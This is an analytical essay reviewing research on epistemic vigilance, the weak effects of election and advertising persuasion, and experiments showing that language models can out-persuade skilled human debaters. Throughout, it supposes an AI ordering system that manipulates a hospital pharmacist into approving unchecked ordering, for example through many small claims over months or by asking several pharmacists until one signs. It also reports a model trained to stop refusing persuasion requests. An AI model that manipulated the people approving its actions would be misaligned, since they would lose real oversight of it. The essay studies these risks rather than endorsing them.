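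Adults seem to check a claim more carefully when it matters to them. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When distracted during a FALSE signal, people tended to remember the sentence as true. Gilbert concluded that the mind first accepts every statement and only afterwards rejects some.

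Sperber and colleagues object that participants in Gilbert's experiment had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. This suggests that people are better protected when a decision is important to them, but a patient persuader might still exploit the effect Gilbert found. It could feed the pharmacist many small claims over several months, none of which matters enough at the time for her to question it.

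### Which way the errors go

Mercier claims that when these checks fail, people more often reject something true than accept something false. His examples include people who doubt that climate change is real or that vaccines work. People reject a message by default when it conflicts with what they already think and they see no sign that the speaker is trustworthy or the argument sound, and many true messages reach them under those conditions.

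Distrust can also prevent people from learning. In a review of Mercier's book, Harkness (2020) cites the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi's finding that his most trusting participants were also the best at working out whom to trust. According to Harkness, people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes discovering they were wrong. Someone who trusts nobody avoids losing money to cheats, but doesn't find out which of the people they turned away were honest.

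Mercier thinks many of the falsehoods that spread widely do so because they fit intuitions people already have. For example, someone with no other information would readily believe that the earth is flat. The idea that a huge wall of ice surrounds it is much less intuitive, and Mercier suspects that even committed flat-earthers would be astonished to bump into one.

This makes some outcomes much easier for a persuader to bring about than others. A system can rely mostly on the pharmacist's own scepticism to keep her from changing anything, or to get her to ignore a colleague's accurate but unwelcome warning. But it has to overcome that scepticism to get her to adopt a surprising new belief. A persuader would have to be able to do both to bring about either answer at will.

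### Liars, swindlers and gurus

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, accepts that people look out for dishonesty but argues that they detect it too poorly for their vigilance to explain why communication survives. In laboratory studies, which typically show people videos of strangers making statements, people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One reason is that they look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people believed that liars look away. Of 46 studies that examined this, five found that liars avert their gaze more often than truth-tellers, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship.

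Michaelian also finds the puppet experiments unconvincing. The experimenters told the children in advance which puppet was mean or a liar. In a similar experiment by Clément and colleagues, children could see for themselves that one puppet gave right answers and another gave strange ones. Children clearly use what they know about a speaker, but these experiments did not test whether they can detect an unreliable speaker when nobody has warned them and they cannot see the mistake. Michaelian thinks communication survives because most people are honest most of the time, so believing nearly everything works well enough.

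Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that this honesty is largely an effect of vigilance. Even poor detection could keep people honest. Suppose a liar gains 10 units if nobody discovers the lie and loses 100 in reputation if somebody does. Lying then benefits the liar on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in eleven. Listeners who exposed a tenth of all lies would make lying a net loss, even though they would look like very poor lie detectors in a laboratory.

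The usual laboratory task also leaves out information that people rely on in real life. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, created an incentive that predicted whether a speaker would lie. Judges who saw the speaker's behaviour and also knew about the incentive separated lies from truths almost perfectly. The behaviour had not given the speakers away, so it was knowing the incentive that helped the judges. Real incentives rarely predict lying so reliably, but people outside the laboratory do seem to rely on more than a speaker's behaviour. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, asked people to fill in an online survey over ten weeks whenever they thought they had caught a lie, and found that many of the discoveries came unexpectedly. They also cite a combined analysis of four earlier studies, in which only 17%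 of the clues that people reported concerned the liar's behaviour.

Another philosopher, Joseph Shieber, suspects in *An Idle and Most False Imposition* that people are vigilant about something other than truth. They clearly judge each other, but they may do so by qualities that have little to do with honesty or knowledge. Michaelian gives the example of baby-faced people, whom others tend to find more trustworthy for no apparent reason.

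These doubts about faces and voices matter less for written messages, which have neither. The reader has only the content and whatever she knows about the writer's motives. Motive was the most useful clue in the experiments by Bond and colleagues, but it may be the hardest to learn for an AI system, since even the developers may not know what the system is trying to achieve.

Mercier recounts how a respectable-looking man once stopped him in the street and conned him out of twenty euros by claiming to be a hospital doctor who had lost his wallet and needed a taxi. He compares this man with Samuel Thompson, who conned strangers in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. Thompson would greet them as if he knew them, complain that people no longer trusted each other, and bet them that they would not trust him with their watch. Some gave him the watch and never saw it again. In a passage that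 appears in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, Mercier suggests that the victims may not have fully trusted Thompson, but were afraid of the scene that would follow if they openly treated a man of their own social standing as a fraud.

Traditions of Conflict replies that this explanation makes manipulation look common. If ordinary good manners can get people to give up their watches, every society gives manipulators a tool they can use. It also makes little practical difference whether the pharmacist approves a proposal because she believes the system or because refusing feels rude. Thompson's trick worked on only some of the people he tried it on, but a swindler who can approach any number of strangers does not need a high success rate. The same is true of a system that needs just one signature and can ask several pharmacists.

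Gurus and cult leaders get past the checks in another way, through their reputation. According to Sperber and colleagues, praise for a leader grows as it passes from person to person, until followers defer to him more than to anyone whose reliability they have tested themselves. When he says something that clashes with what they know, many assume it has a deeper meaning that he understands and they do not, because rejecting it would mean doubting him. Mercier adds that people often profess strange beliefs for reasons other than thinking them true, such as to impress or please others. This plausibly explains many harmless beliefs, but it fits less well with followers who give up their savings or their lives on a leader's word.

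Sperber and colleagues concede that although people in conversation may notice that two witnesses got their story from the same place, they are much less likely to notice this across a whole population. There, a claim can spread simply because many people already repeat it. In the model of Levy and colleagues, a persuader exploits this by passing one weak piece of evidence through many sources that appear independent. Courts and scientific journals do some of the checking that individuals cannot, by questioning witnesses and examining evidence. A hospital could do the same by having a committee trace the system's claims back to their sources.

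### Whether the checks work on machines

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's case for human speakers but denies that it carries over to AI. People who speak confidently put their reputations at risk, and those reputations suffer over time if their confidence is repeatedly misplaced. Listeners therefore have some reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Developers train language models towards answers that readers prefer, which can make the models sound confident and fluent without a reputation at risk. In the calculation about lying, the penalty of 100 for discovery might then be close to zero. That is probably too low for commercial chatbots, because the companies that run them have reputations and users can leave. A penalty near zero is more plausible for an anonymous account that its operator can replace within minutes.

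Some people may rely on a language model because they see the people available to them as biased or unreliable and the model as more neutral or competent. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) calls this "deferred trust". Such people are still being vigilant, but if the model misleads them, they are wary of the wrong party.

People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both groups, with instructions to argue the opposite of each person's initial position. Participants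 who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more likely to come round to its position.

The explanation seems to be that people saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Arguing back is one way to test a claim, so people who don't bother lose part of their check on what they are told, even if they never decided to trust the speaker. The effect may well be smaller when more is at stake than the best time for a run. For example, a pharmacist has professional reasons to challenge a request for unchecked ordering, whoever sends it.

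People may also listen more willingly to the other side of a political issue when they think AI is presenting it. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,061 people in total. Each person read a message that argued against their own position, such as a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. Everyone on the same side of an issue read the same text, which the researchers attributed to AI for some readers and to a person for others.

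Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Lu and colleagues. In the first two, people were more receptive to the message when they thought AI had written it. In the third they were more willing to share the arguments and look for more information, and in the fourth they felt less hostile towards the other side. Lu and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that people changed their minds more. Readers thought AI was better informed and less biased than a human source, and that it was not trying as hard to persuade them. The last assumption is the dangerous one, because it would be false of any AI set up to persuade.

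Other work has found that a message's supposed author makes no significant difference to how much it persuades people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short message about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The message was labelled as the work of a human policy expert or an expert AI model, or had no label. AI had written all the messages (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*). Participants moved towards the message's position by 9.74 points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far people moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it. Older participants, however, reacted more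 negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

These results may be compatible. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose less divisive policies, so their readers may have had little hostility that an AI label could reduce. Their readers also had nobody to argue with, so any tendency to argue less with an AI than with a person could not have affected the results.

Some experiments suggest otherwise. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI than when they were labeled as coming from a human. But how persuasive people think an argument is may be a poor guide to how much it changes their views, which the Gallegos experiment measured directly.

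Without labels, readers have to guess whether AI wrote a text, and their guesses may not protect them from misinformation. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people recognised accurate health texts as AI-made 69.7% of the time but pseudoscientific ones only 48.5%, perhaps because careful, precise wording sounds more like a machine. Attributing a text to AI did not seem to affect whether people believed misinformation.

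The European Union and the United States both have laws or proposals that call for AI labels. Readers can learn from such a label that an AI wrote a message, but knowing what the writer stands to gain is much more useful for checking it. Judging by the experiments on incentives, the pharmacist would benefit more from a notice that the system writing to her has the goal of getting her approval.

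## The evidence that mass persuasion has weak effects

If people are as hard to influence as Mercier believes, attempts at mass persuasion should mostly fail. Election campaigns are a good test because they employ professionals, spend heavily and end in votes that researchers can count.

### Election campaigns

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and not others, usually chosen at random. The contact included letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. The paper's best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. In the 40 experiments that predated the paper, contact during the last two months of a campaign seemed to persuade about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic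 reading of the data.

Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organisation. In the randomised ones, voters first took an online survey on many subjects, which made them less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited them and either delivered a placebo message or asked which issue mattered most to them and explained the candidates' records on it. The follow-up surveys compared only people who had answered the door, so voters the canvassers hadn't reached did not dilute the measured effect.

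Door-to-door visits between late August and mid-October 2016 had no measurable effect on vote choice as the election approached. When Kalla and Broockman combined these results with the earlier studies of personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. A hundred conversations at the door might therefore win one or two votes, or none.

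The canvassers were capable of winning support and raising turnout. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, where the party's voters choose its nominee, they raised support for the candidate they backed by about 11 percentage points, nearly three times the average effect in other primaries. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly 2 points.

Timing mattered as well. Three campaigns tried the same kind of contact early and late, with these effects in percentage points:

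| Contact | Early, measured at once | Early, measured later | Close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads, state governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits, US Senate | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who surveyed voters only the day after an early visit would have concluded that canvassing works well.

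Kalla and Broockman think one more message adds little by the end of a general election because voters already know which party each candidate belongs to and have heard the arguments from both sides. Campaign contact does have clear effects in primaries and in votes on a single policy, where voters have no party labels to guide them.

### Advertisements

People can ignore a television ad more easily than a canvasser. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) avoided this problem in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* by having people watch the ads. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans and 49 real campaign ads. Each week they randomly assigned people to see either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked them about the candidates.

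According to the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, 91–96% of people shown a campaign ad later reported seeing one, compared with 2–4% of the control group. Yet the ads moved opinions of a candidate by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from zero even in a study of this size.

An average that small could hide large effects in opposite directions, for example if an ad won over Democrats and repelled Republicans. Coppock and colleagues looked for such variation and found little. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to persuade than party supporters. Primary ads did no better than general-election ads, which is somewhat at odds with Kalla and Broockman's account.

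Surveys taken straight after an ad might not show how people vote. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) therefore randomised digital advertisements by area, delivered more than 1.1 million views and examined the votes cast. They too found only a small effect.

Commercial advertising has a longer record, but it is harder to study because companies advertise most where they expect to sell most. In the United States, companies buy up to 80% of television advertising far in advance, often in bulk, so how much of it runs in a given town in a given week depends partly on which slots happen to be available. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) used this chance variation to compare sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods under different amounts of advertising.

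For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014% in the long run, so doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. Two-thirds of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. More than 80% of the brands lost money on the last advertising they bought in a typical week, and only a third seemed to gain from advertising at all.

Earlier reviews of published studies put the average effect above 0.15%, roughly ten times the new median. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that journals were more likely to publish large effects, and that managers believed those results. However, many of these brands were already familiar to shoppers, and an ad for an unfamiliar product can tell people something new.

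All of these studies measure the effect of adding a little persuasion to the large amount people already receive. If the effects added up, so that one extra ad won 0.7 points and ten won 7, a whole campaign could matter a lot. Nobody has shown that they do, but the experiments do not rule it out.

### Propaganda under dictatorship

A dictatorship can silence its opponents and repeat its message for years, so propaganda ought to work better there than in an American election. Nazi Germany is the best-studied case, and the evidence from it is mixed.

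*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) estimated how Hitler's speeches from 1927 to 1933 affected the Nazis' election results. The effect was negligible in every election except the presidential runoff of 1932. That campaign was unusually short, and it was one-sided because Hitler's opponent, the 84-year-old Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. Even so, Hitler gained only one or two percentage points in the places where he held rallies, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*, and he lost. People who never saw a rally could still read about Hitler in the newspaper, so the study measures the effect of his visits, not of Nazi propaganda overall.

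Radio had larger effects once the Nazis controlled it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* that it helped the party enrol members while the Nazis were establishing their dictatorship, and that it later incited attacks on Jews and led ordinary citizens to denounce them to the authorities. But the effect depended on what listeners already believed. Anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where it had historically been low.

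Schooling probably did more than radio or cinema. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that covered 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, according to The Durango Herald. They found that Germans born in the 1930s, who had grown up under the Nazis, held the most extreme anti-Semitic views half a century after the regime fell. Earlier attitudes mattered here too, as anti-Semitism had increased most among people born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914.

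Propaganda can do terrible harm even if it can't convince people of whatever the propagandist wants. Nazi broadcasts did not reliably steer listeners, since they made some towns more hostile to Jews and others less so. This was partly because the Nazis sent much the same programme to every town, whereas an AI could send each listener a different one.

The schools are a more worrying precedent. Teachers taught the same children for years, the children could not leave, and the state suppressed other views. Few persuaders have that much control over adults in a democracy.

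### Deep canvassing and partisan television

Some human persuasion does have lasting effects in a free society. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long doorstep conversation, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories with the voter. Broockman and Kalla tested this in Miami in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), where 56 canvassers talked with 501 voters, some about transgender people and the others about an unrelated subject. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when they were judged for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences.

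A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. It also raised support for a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed voters opposing arguments. The effects of persuasion can therefore last and withstand counterarguments, at least on a subject where people had not yet firmly taken sides.

In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman then tested which part of the method mattered. In one experiment, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. Otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories had a small effect that lasted at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 53rd percentile.

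Partisan television also seems to change votes. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had added the conservative channel Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they had not. Chance largely determined which towns got it early. Across 9,256 towns, the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Only some people in each town watched, so the effect on viewers was larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel had convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one counts the audience.

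Fox News had an advantage over most advertisers because its viewers chose to spend hours watching it. Broockman and Kalla later paid regular Fox News viewers to watch its rival CNN for a month in 2020. Some of the viewers' factual beliefs and political attitudes changed, but the changes largely faded after the payments stopped and most viewers chose to return to their old viewing habits.

### Why the effects are weak

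There are at least five explanations for the generally weak effects, and each leads to a different forecast for AI. They can all be partly true.

**People do not notice the message.** This must partly explain the weak effects in ordinary life, where most people skip ads and throw away leaflets. But it can't be the whole explanation, since effects stayed small even when people watched the ad or talked to the canvasser.

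**Opposing campaigns may cancel out.** Kalla and Broockman point out that replies from the opposing campaign cannot explain a zero effect in an experiment that randomises individuals, because that campaign does not know which voters are in the control group and so cannot reply only to the others. But rival messages can also weaken persuasion because a further argument from either side has little effect on a voter who has already heard the best arguments from both. That would explain why canvassing worked in the summer and stopped working in the autumn, and why Hitler's speeches helped only when his opponent was silent.

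**People already hold firm views.** Campaign contact persuaded voters in primaries but not in general elections, where most voters already support a party. The Nazi studies also fit this explanation, since propaganda was most effective where it agreed with existing prejudice. But if firm views explained the weak effects, independents should be easier to persuade than loyal partisans, and neither Kalla and Broockman nor Coppock and colleagues found that they were.

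**Messages are generic and one-way.** Unlike advertisements, Working America's canvassers could answer objections, and they tailored what they said to each voter's main concern, yet they still failed to persuade voters near the election. Their conversations followed a script, however, and the success of deep canvassing suggests that the kind of conversation matters.

**Human persuaders lack skill.** Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that it is hard to predict which ads will persuade, and that campaigns can do better by testing them. Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on similar voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this approach gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls,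 experience and intuition.

Another campaign succeeded by telling voters something they did not know about a candidate on an issue they cared about. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator often took the other side. The letters corrected that belief and changed the vote of about 4 in every 100 recipients. Kalla and Broockman warn that the few successes close to a general election could be flukes. They also warn that most campaigns could not copy them because most voters do not answer surveys, although an AI that already talked with those voters every day would not need a survey.

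How much campaigns could gain from better messages is less clear. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the true effects of their ads on vote choice varied with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the effects follow a bell curve, a campaign that could pick the best of 100 such ads would gain nearly 6 points instead of the average 0.7. That would be valuable in a close race but far too little to decide each person's vote. The calculation assumes that AI would choose among ads like those that professionals already make. If even the best professionals are much less persuasive than it is possible to be, the range of their ads is a poor guide to how persuasive an AI's ads could be.

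| If the main reason for weak effects is that ... | ... then more persuasive AI would |
|---|---|
| people do not notice messages | change little, unless people choose to talk with it |
| rival messages leave little to add | change little wherever people still hear the other side |
| people already hold firm views | do most on unfamiliar subjects, and least on party politics |
| messages are generic and one-way | do much better, because it can hold a separate conversation with everyone |
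| human persuaders lack skill | do much better, and keep improving as its skill grows |

The two sides of the debate about AI disagree mainly about why mass persuasion has weak effects. People who expect AI to steer human choices can attribute the weak effects to the limits of human persuaders, which AI could overcome, while skeptics can attribute them to limits that audiences place on any persuader. If those limits were attention and rival messages, better arguments would change little.

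Working America's results partly support the doubters. Using much the same approach each time, the organisation gained 11 points in a primary, about 6 points in a Senate race in August and nothing in the same race by election day. Its skill can hardly have changed that much, so most of the difference must come from the circumstances. But an experiment with human canvassers cannot rule out that a far more skilful persuader could still have succeeded in the autumn.

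Attention also limits mass persuasion, however skilled the persuader is. If only one voter in ten hears a message, even a persuader who convinces every listener changes at most a tenth of the votes directly. But this limit does not protect the hospital pharmacist, whose job requires her to read the ordering system's proposal. She has no party to tell her the answer, and she may hear no other side unless a colleague speaks up. She is more like a voter in a primary than in a general election, so the near-zero results are less reassuring for her than for democracy.

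## How AI compares with skilled human persuaders, and why

If mass persuasion has weak effects partly because human persuaders lack skill, it matters how much more skilled AI is. Until recently, AI seemed about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

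That average mixes very different experiments. In four of the seven studies, people read a single message, and three of those four used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when Hölbling and colleagues finished their search in May 2025. In the other three studies, people had a conversation, and in at least two of those the model did better than the human persuaders.

In one of the two, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people talk with GPT-4 or with another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-4 had personal information about the person it was talking to, its odds of winning that person over were 81% higher than those of a human without such information. That increase would raise an even chance only to about 64%. The human persuaders were ordinary online participants who earned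 nothing extra for succeeding.

### A quiz with right and wrong targets

In the second experiment, described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. (Others often cite this paper under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted as they went with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose their assigned answer.

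Unlike most persuasion experiments, this one comes close to measuring steering, because the persuader's aim varied at random and the outcome was a choice.

| Persuader | Correct answers if the aim is the right answer | Correct answers if the aim is the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Paid humans | 78% | 62% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% | 27 |

If a persuader could get people to give whichever answer it wanted 99% of the time, their answers would be foregone conclusions and it would score 98. Claude steered people nearly twice as strongly as the paid humans did, but its score was little more than a quarter of 98. Even when Claude argued for the wrong answer, people gave the right one more than half the time.

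Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and the gap narrowed by about a point per question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. If someone stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they followed its advice dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, but there was no such drop for human persuaders.

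This looks like epistemic vigilance, but the quiz made vigilance unusually easy. Claude had to mislead people on about half of the questions, so they had many chances to catch it. People would get no such practice at catching lies from a system that gave honest advice for months and lied only about the decision it was trying to influence.

The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, people took DeepSeek v3's advice 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for humans on the same kinds of question, a gap that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues looked for differences in style that might explain why Claude did better. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more words expressing total conviction, such as "completely". Only the conviction words helped explain its advantage in every version of the analysis. This explanation is tentative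 because counting words ignores how a persuader uses them.

### Tournament winners, canvassers and champion debaters

Because paying ordinary people does not make them experts, Hackenburg and colleagues sought more skilled opponents for the AI in the debater experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Later they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

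These experts could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters were also paid for about eight hours of research. The table gives effects on the 0 to 100 agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The last column compares each group with the AI's average of about 12.9 points across all three experiments on opinions. (The average was 13.9 in the first two experiments alone.) The AI led on all ten issues. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the stance, and somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue.

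The human groups were surprisingly similar in persuasiveness. People who had beaten a thousand rivals in a tournament, or spent years in competitive debating, had an effect only two to four points above an ordinary participant's. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points. The statistical method behind that figure pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which hides some of the variation between people. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates stood out as higher than the AI's, whereas chance alone would produce about 16.

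However, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might be more persuasive than champion debaters. The set-up may also have held the debaters back. They had to persuade strangers in writing, whereas canvassers normally talk face to face, and many real persuaders already have their listener's trust. The software also stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. The results are therefore compatible with Linch's judgement that AI in the laboratory is still less persuasive than the best humans.

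Board game players have learned from machines that beat them, so 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. The AI they faced in that experiment still beat them by 4.1 points.

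### Slowing the AI down

Eight hours with the winner's methods barely helped the debaters, so they may have lacked something other than method. The AI typically produced a 294-word reply in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

In the coaching experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested an AI held to human limits on reply length and speed. Its replies averaged about 51 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. The estimated difference between this AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), while the same models without the limits did 4.2 points better.

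So at an equal pace the AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and its lead came from writing much more in the same time. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, we can't tell which mattered more. Speed could matter on its own, for instance, because a long wait may bore people whatever the reply says.

This result helps show where AI's advantage comes from, but it offers little protection against it. Nobody forces a real system to type slowly, and someone reading a proposal at work has no reason to want a slower one. The result is also evidence against one picture of superhuman persuasion, in which a machine finds a few words that no human would have thought of, because these models' short messages were no better than those of the best-prepared humans.

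### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry extra facts. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. A fact-checker could look up a figure for how many families the two-child cap affects, but "The two-child cap affects many families" would be too vague to count for much. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. The reported gains from coaching imply that the debaters made about three before coaching and between four and five afterward.

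Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of humans and versions of AI (R² = 0.89). The fitted line used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling went with the same gain in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference.

Each point behind that high R² is the average for a whole group, such as the debaters or one AI model, and averaging smooths out most of the differences between individual reactions. Nobody could predict whether a particular listener will change her mind by counting claims. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the group results, because the coached debaters matched the slowed AI with fewer than half as many. Either they chose better claims, or they did something else that counting claims doesn't measure.

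Groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, so the graph alone cannot prove that facts persuaded people. Two other findings make this more likely. People who talked with the slowed AI rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one element at a time from AI conversations about conspiracy theories. Removing the facts and arguments weakened the effect, but halving the length of the replies did not.

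### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In the debater experiments, the AI followed instructions from an earlier study, the largest on the question. For that study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and what it knew about the person.

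| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
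| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. OpenAI has not published what it changed, but the update made a bigger difference to persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in computing power would be expected to, based on the study's results. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%.

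The draft-selection method tests the idea that AI could rehearse on a model of its listener. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the system wrote at least a dozen drafts and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3, and made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. Rehearsal works, but on this evidence its value depends on having drafts that differ as well as on predicting their effects.

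Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations gained only 0.3 points, which could be chance. By contrast, Dalmiere and colleagues, who had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, found that training a small model on persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Training it further on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. But their model may have had more room to improve, because they had first trained it on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests. Single texts also may not be a good guide to conversations. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in their study, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with their models beat a written message by about three points or more.

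Personal information helped much less than people worried about "microtargeting" might expect. In tests, models received the person's initial view, the reasons they gave for it, and up to nine facts such as their age and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one. This is hard to reconcile with Salvi's much smaller experiment, in which GPT-4 seemed much more persuasive when it had information about its opponent. These results don't show what a system could do with years of someone's private messages, which would reveal far more about what persuades that person than a list of demographic facts.

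Models were less persuasive when told to imitate deep canvassing or appeal to people's moral values than when told only to be as persuasive as they could. This is surprising because exchanging stories on the doorstep worked for human canvassers, while argument alone failed. Perhaps a chatbot's stories are less persuasive because it has not lived through anything. The topics also differed, since the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice against a group of people and the chatbots were arguing about policies.

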